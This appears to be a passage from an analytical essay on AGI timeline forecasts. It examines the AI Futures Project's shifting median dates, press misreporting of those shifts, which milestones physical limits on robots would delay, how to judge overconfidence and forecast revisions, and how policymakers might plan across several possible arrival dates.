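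That is reasonable for someone so unsure about when AGI will arrive, but for someone who expects it in 2027, a few years of slow adoption would last longer than the wait for AGI itself. Competition would probably shorten the delay more in software and weapons than in medicine or construction, where a single country or company can't easily ignore the rules. Adoption seems unlikely to take decades if AI can do a skilled employee's job without supervision, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such AI is close.

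### Which milestones do physical limits delay?

The limits on robots and factories affect some milestones a great deal and others not at all.

| Milestone | What it needs from the physical world | Delay from limits on robots and factories |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher | Data centres | None |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Data centres | None |
| AGI on Metaculus | One robot that can assemble a model car | Little |
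| AI that can do every human task or occupation | Robots that are good enough, but not many of them | Depends on hands and reliability |
| Transformative AI, defined by economic growth | Probably millions of robots, and new factories | Several years or more |
| Self-sufficient AI | Automation of the whole supply chain | Possibly decades |

The fourth row covers the milestones in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who estimated when full automation would be feasible, not when it would happen. Poor robot hands are therefore a reason to expect later dates for these milestones, but slow factory construction is not.

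If TED-AI arrives at the end of 2027 and immediately makes robots useful, factories might be making up to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, based on Denain and Rivière's plausible range. If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of three people, a year's production would replace 30 million workers. If two billion people do physical work, that is only 1.5% of them. Transformative AI, with growth at the rate of an industrial revolution, could then arrive in the early or middle 2030s, or later if adoption is slow. AI 2027 puts it in 2028, which requires superintelligence that can greatly shorten every step.

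AI could still change the world greatly before there are many robots. It could direct human workers, as in Forethought's first stage, or speed up software, weapons design and the parts of science that need few experiments. Toby Ord defines transformative AI as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. AI that meets this definition might therefore arrive before any boom in factory-building.

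Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that people who expect a gradual transition over decades usually believe in two bottlenecks, one on AI research and the other on automating the economy. AI 2027 mainly disputes the first. Someone can therefore think that its forecast of a million robots a month is several years too early and still expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

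## When is a short-horizon forecast overconfident, and what do errors cost?

The members of the AI Futures Project were moving their dates later a year before they forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) for 2027. Because the group publishes its old forecasts alongside its new ones, it is a good case for telling sensible revision from overconfidence.

### How the forecasts moved

The table gives median dates for AGI from two members of the AI Futures Project, who use the term to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The group compiled the forecasts made up to January 2026 from old posts and estimated Kokotajlo's first two from his answers on Metaculus. The last row is approximate because the group said only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

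| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the whole team gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

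Forecasts for the Automated Coder (AC), an earlier milestone, are easy to confuse with forecasts for AGI. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. The 2028 date he gave in April 2025, when AI 2027 came out, was for AGI, and his AGI median in April 2026 was still about a year later than that.

### How the press reported the changes

In January 2026, news outlets reported the later dates. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprinted Guardian story, Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

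In a correction that month, the AI Futures Project explained that such stories compared its old most likely year with dates from a single run of the new model with every input set to its median. Several of the stories also attributed those dates to Kokotajlo, although the website was displaying a forecast based on Lifland's inputs. The apparent delay of several years was therefore a difference between two different statistics and, in some stories, between two people's forecasts.

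Running a model on median inputs doesn't give its median date. Suppose AGI requires two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Setting both inputs to their medians gives 2030, but the chance that both breakthroughs have arrived by then is only 25%, so the median date for AGI is later.

The group accepted that it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs and added a paragraph about uncertainty to AI 2027. Careful readers could have learned from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published with the scenario, that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. That post also described the story as roughly "80th percentile fast", meaning that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly. But the people who wrote the scenario weren't always precise about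 what its timeline represented. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that one could debate whether it was a median or a mode.

News coverage lagged behind changes in Kokotajlo's forecast. In October, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2034, but by then Kokotajlo's dates had been moving earlier for six months. Weeks later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year. A reader who saw only the headlines would think the forecasters had swung from certainty about 2027 to 2034 and back.

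### The predictable-revision test

If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance but expects to say 40% next month, the forecast should already be 40%. A well-calibrated forecaster therefore shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go, at least on average:

probability today = average of the possible probabilities tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is

Upward and downward revisions need not be equally likely, even when they average out to zero. Suppose there is a 25% chance that next month's results raise the forecast from 30% to 60%, and a 75% chance that they lower it to 20%. The average is still 30%, but the forecaster will usually revise downwards. Similarly, median dates tend to drift later in small steps while nothing happens, and occasionally jump much earlier.

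Lifland's early forecasts fail this test. Between 2021 and April 2025 his median moved earlier five times in a row. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going earlier would have been 1 in 32. In 2021 he deliberately discounted short timelines because he thought people who work on AI safety are biased towards them. By July 2022 he had concluded that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks. The same surprise, that language models kept improving, may also explain several later revisions, but in that case the first revision should have been larger.

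Since April 2025 the revisions have gone both ways, so they no longer suggest an obvious bias. Whether they were too large depends on what we compare them with. Kokotajlo's median moved by two and a half years and then back by one and a half. Those shifts are small compared with his 80% interval, which ran from 2027 to after 2050, so he was not claiming to know the year.

The movement looks larger in probabilities. Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast implies about a 40% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, and his January 2026 forecast implies about 15%. For November 2026 we can use 50%, the middle of the team's range. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 15% should later reach 50% at most 30% of the time, because the event should happen in half of those cases, and half of 30% is the whole 15%. By similar reasoning, a forecast of 40% should fall to 15% at most 71% of the time. The chance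 of both moves is therefore at most 0.71 × 0.30, or about 21%.

Together, the swing and METR's finding suggest that the forecasts of early 2026 put too little probability on very early dates, though their late dates were spread widely enough. The team's most aggressive model had given METR's finding less than a 4% chance. A one-in-five event is weak evidence on its own, however, and these probabilities are only estimates.

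Other forecasters have also moved in both directions. In 2025 Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. He also saw a case for raising his probability for 2033, since the steady trend had become easier to trust. In 2026 he shifted to expecting faster progress and explained his mistake in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. Readers can use an explanation like this to judge whether the forecaster has fixed the error, which they can't do from a new date alone.

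Two critics apply the test to the many people who changed their forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz asks what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying, and thinks many of the updates should have come months earlier. That is right for anyone who mostly believed the companies, but people who doubted them had reason to wait for an outside check. Tadepalli thinks people updated too fast and finds their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". If forecasters react strongly to alarming evidence but hardly at all to reassuring evidence, such as OpenAI's survey of its own researchers, they will move their dates earlier too often and later have to move them back.

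New evidence should also make a forecast narrower on average. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty about AC, the AI Futures Project answered that it should, "or else we're messing something up". But uncertainty could easily grow if progress seems slower, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

### Uncertainty about the model

A simulation varies a model's inputs, but every run uses the same equations. If the equations are wrong, the spread of the results will usually understate the real uncertainty. The forecasters know this and adjust for it by hand.

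In August 2026, as Lifland and colleagues describe, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave AC a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. One way to reproduce the adjustment is to give the model 80% of the weight and a slower view the other 20%:

- by 2030: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%
- by 2035: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

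Adjusting for a small amount of doubt nearly doubles the chance that AC arrives after January 2035, from just over 10% to 20%. To allow for delays that the model leaves out, Halstead also required at least six months between AC and TED-AI in a quarter of the simulations.

Lifland has twice adjusted his team's model forecasts to allow for mistakes that nobody had noticed. In April 2025 the model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own forecast was 2030, mainly for this reason. The model did contain mistakes, and correcting them moved the date later. In August 2026 he made a smaller adjustment because the new model was better tested. Scott Alexander allows for larger errors in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, leaving some probability for dates after 2045 in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

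All these adjustments moved probability towards later dates, but AI then turned out to be speeding up research faster than the model had predicted. A mistake in a model can make its dates too late as easily as too early, so someone who distrusts a model but doesn't know which way it errs should widen the forecast in both directions. None of these forecasters seems to have added much probability to the early end.

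### When several methods agree

Kokotajlo's three anchors agreed in August, and most of the team's six methods agreed in November. How much such agreement is worth depends on whether the methods share their errors. If n methods each have a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, then:

typical error of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Suppose each of six methods is typically wrong by 12 months. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 5 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is wrong by about 11 months, so six methods are hardly better than one. The correlation among the November methods is probably high, because nearly all of them rely on the same year of data from Anthropic. A similar assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind would reduce the uncertainty far more than a seventh way of extrapolating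 Anthropic's data.

People can share errors too. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies have overlapping social networks and incentives, so the same optimistic or pessimistic story can spread among them.

### Vivid scenarios and hidden conditions

Adding details to a story makes its date easier to believe but makes the story less likely to come true. Ten independent details, each 80% likely, have only an 11% chance of all being right. A story's date can also stay fixed after the forecasters have changed their minds. AI 2027 kept its date after Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved, and Astral Codex Ten admits this was partly "because it would be annoying to change".

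Readers can also be overconfident because they overlook the November forecast's assumption that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown. To forecast what will actually happen, they have to estimate how likely a slowdown is. If TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule this out, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

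The forecasters themselves are trying to prevent the condition from being met. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes their July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies disclose more and spreading power among more companies and countries. Forecasting a danger is consistent with trying to prevent it. But if governments or companies do slow development, 2027 could pass without a SAR, and nobody would know whether the forecast had been right. The forecasters could reduce this problem by stating in advance how long a delay must be to count as substantial.

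### The cost of dates that are too early

About two months after *AI 2027* came out, a LessWrong user called Valentine posted *Consider chilling out in 2028*. The post suggests that if the world in January 2028 still feels basically like mid-2025, people worried about AI should stop and question their focus on doom. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, which investors place in advance to sell a share if it falls to a set price, because they may not think clearly later.

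The essay mostly argues that prolonged alarm harms people. Fear helps them escape an immediate danger such as a house fire, but it only exhausts them when the danger unfolds over decades. Valentine has seen people burn out, justify deceit because the stakes seemed so high, and wonder whether to save for retirement or have children. Valentine also guesses that some of the alarm comes from old psychological wounds. That would be very hard to test, and it wouldn't show whether the forecasts are accurate.

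One reply was that 2028 is a poor checkpoint because most people with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. Even the AI Futures Project put more probability on 2029 than on 2027. That was a strong objection in 2025, but it has become weaker. Compare a forecaster who expects fast progress with a sceptic who gives it a 2% chance by the end of 2027:

| Fast forecaster's probability by the end of 2027 | How strongly non-arrival favours the sceptic |
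|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 70% | 3.3 to 1 |

The team forecasts that a SAR is "likely" in 2027. If that means a probability of about 70%, and none arrives that year even though nobody has slowed development, someone who currently finds the two views equally plausible should lower their probability for the fast view to about 23%. Valentine's date is now a reasonable time to reconsider the November forecast, though not to conclude that AI poses no danger.

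Missed dates can also damage the credibility of people who never endorsed them. Surprising forecasts get the most attention, so the public may remember 2027 as the prediction of everyone who worried about AI. The harm would be worst if the warning were only a few years early.

Believing an early date can also lead to hasty decisions. Sarma and colleagues give examples from regulation, where badly designed rules can burden start-ups more than large companies and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions lost this way. Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips, then became a target because every manufacturer expected its rivals to meet it. Early AGI dates may similarly attract money and staff to the companies racing to build AGI.

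### The cost of dates that are too late

The main harm from expecting AGI too late is lost preparation time. Governments need years to set up retraining programmes or improve unemployment insurance, so they can't wait until people start losing their jobs. Hiring people who can test a dangerous model before its release also takes time. Sarma and colleagues expect that if AGI comes in the early 2030s and a government has planned for 2050, companies will deploy dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards and regulators will improvise.

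Many people conclude that it is always safer to assume early dates, since unnecessary preparation costs much less than a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues object that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending. Writing out the comparison shows what is missing. Starting to prepare now is worthwhile if:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that AI arrives before preparations started later would be finished, L is the harm if nobody has prepared, r is the share of that harm that the preparations would prevent, and C is the extra cost of starting now. If p is 10% and L is 100 times C, starting now is worthwhile only if the preparations would prevent more than a tenth of the harm. People who argue for urgency usually give reasons to think L is huge, but a large L can't justify a measure that wouldn't work. Sarma and colleagues make a related criticism, that telling an official an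 event has a 20% chance is little help unless the forecast also shows how that chance would change under different policies.

Sceptics face the same problem. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) broadly sympathises with the view that progress will be slower and more uneven than the shortest timelines imply. But he knows of no decisive argument for it, so he thinks sceptics must accept that they might be wrong and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge the speed and scale of the change but not its direction.

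### Planning for more than one date

Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for AGI without first agreeing on when it will arrive, as military planners prepare for a possible war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Some investments are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical staff in government, independent testing and ways for countries to coordinate. Other policies should depend on different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to an AI system's capabilities before a company releases it, and should assume the earlier plausible dates for AGI. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs if the government has already built the means to deliver it.

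They also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them reassess their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or doing most of the work in more than half of AI research.

The software example shows how hard such triggers are to apply. METR's latest measured time horizon is about one working week at 50% success. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach two weeks around March 2027. But Greenblatt found much longer time horizons on tasks that are easy to check, so AI may already have passed two weeks on those tasks. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise against automatic responses, noting that policy changed little as AI passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable. Governments can just as easily ignore a trigger that requires only a discussion, so it would help to name beforehand who must meet and which decisions they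 will reconsider.

They are less convincing when they write that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has "limited operational consequence". That may be true of a long research programme, but an agency that needs two years to hire and train its staff would be ready for 2030 and not for 2027. They acknowledge that many preparations they recommend would come too late under the shortest timelines.

Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work if the crucial events happen in 2027 and have a fallback if they don't. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it came that soon. For a government, this favours measures it can take quickly and keep up for years, such as better security at AI companies, over emergency measures it could sustain for only a few months.

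### A checklist for reading a forecast

Forecasters most often leave out a resolution test, a statement of what would prove the forecast right or wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to supply one for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI". It defines the term more precisely and describes what progress before 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to be likely. It estimates about a 6% chance that the prediction will come true, but gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction and asks for intermediate ones that people could check sooner.

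A forecaster's record should include how they responded to their mistakes. Sarma and colleagues describe a forecasting experiment on AI benchmarks that ran from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI researchers and superforecasters expected too little progress. By the second year the researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

| Item | What to ask | The November 2026 forecast |
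|---|---|---|
| Milestone | What must the AI be able to do? | SAR: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Distribution | How likely is it by several different dates? | SAR "likely" in 2027; TED-AI 35–65% before 2028 |
| Condition | What does the forecast assume? | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Resolution test | What would outsiders see if it were right or wrong? | Unclear, because it depends on what a company would choose |
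| Record | How have the forecaster's earlier predictions done? | AI 2027 ran somewhat early; the August 2026 model underestimated AI's effect on research |
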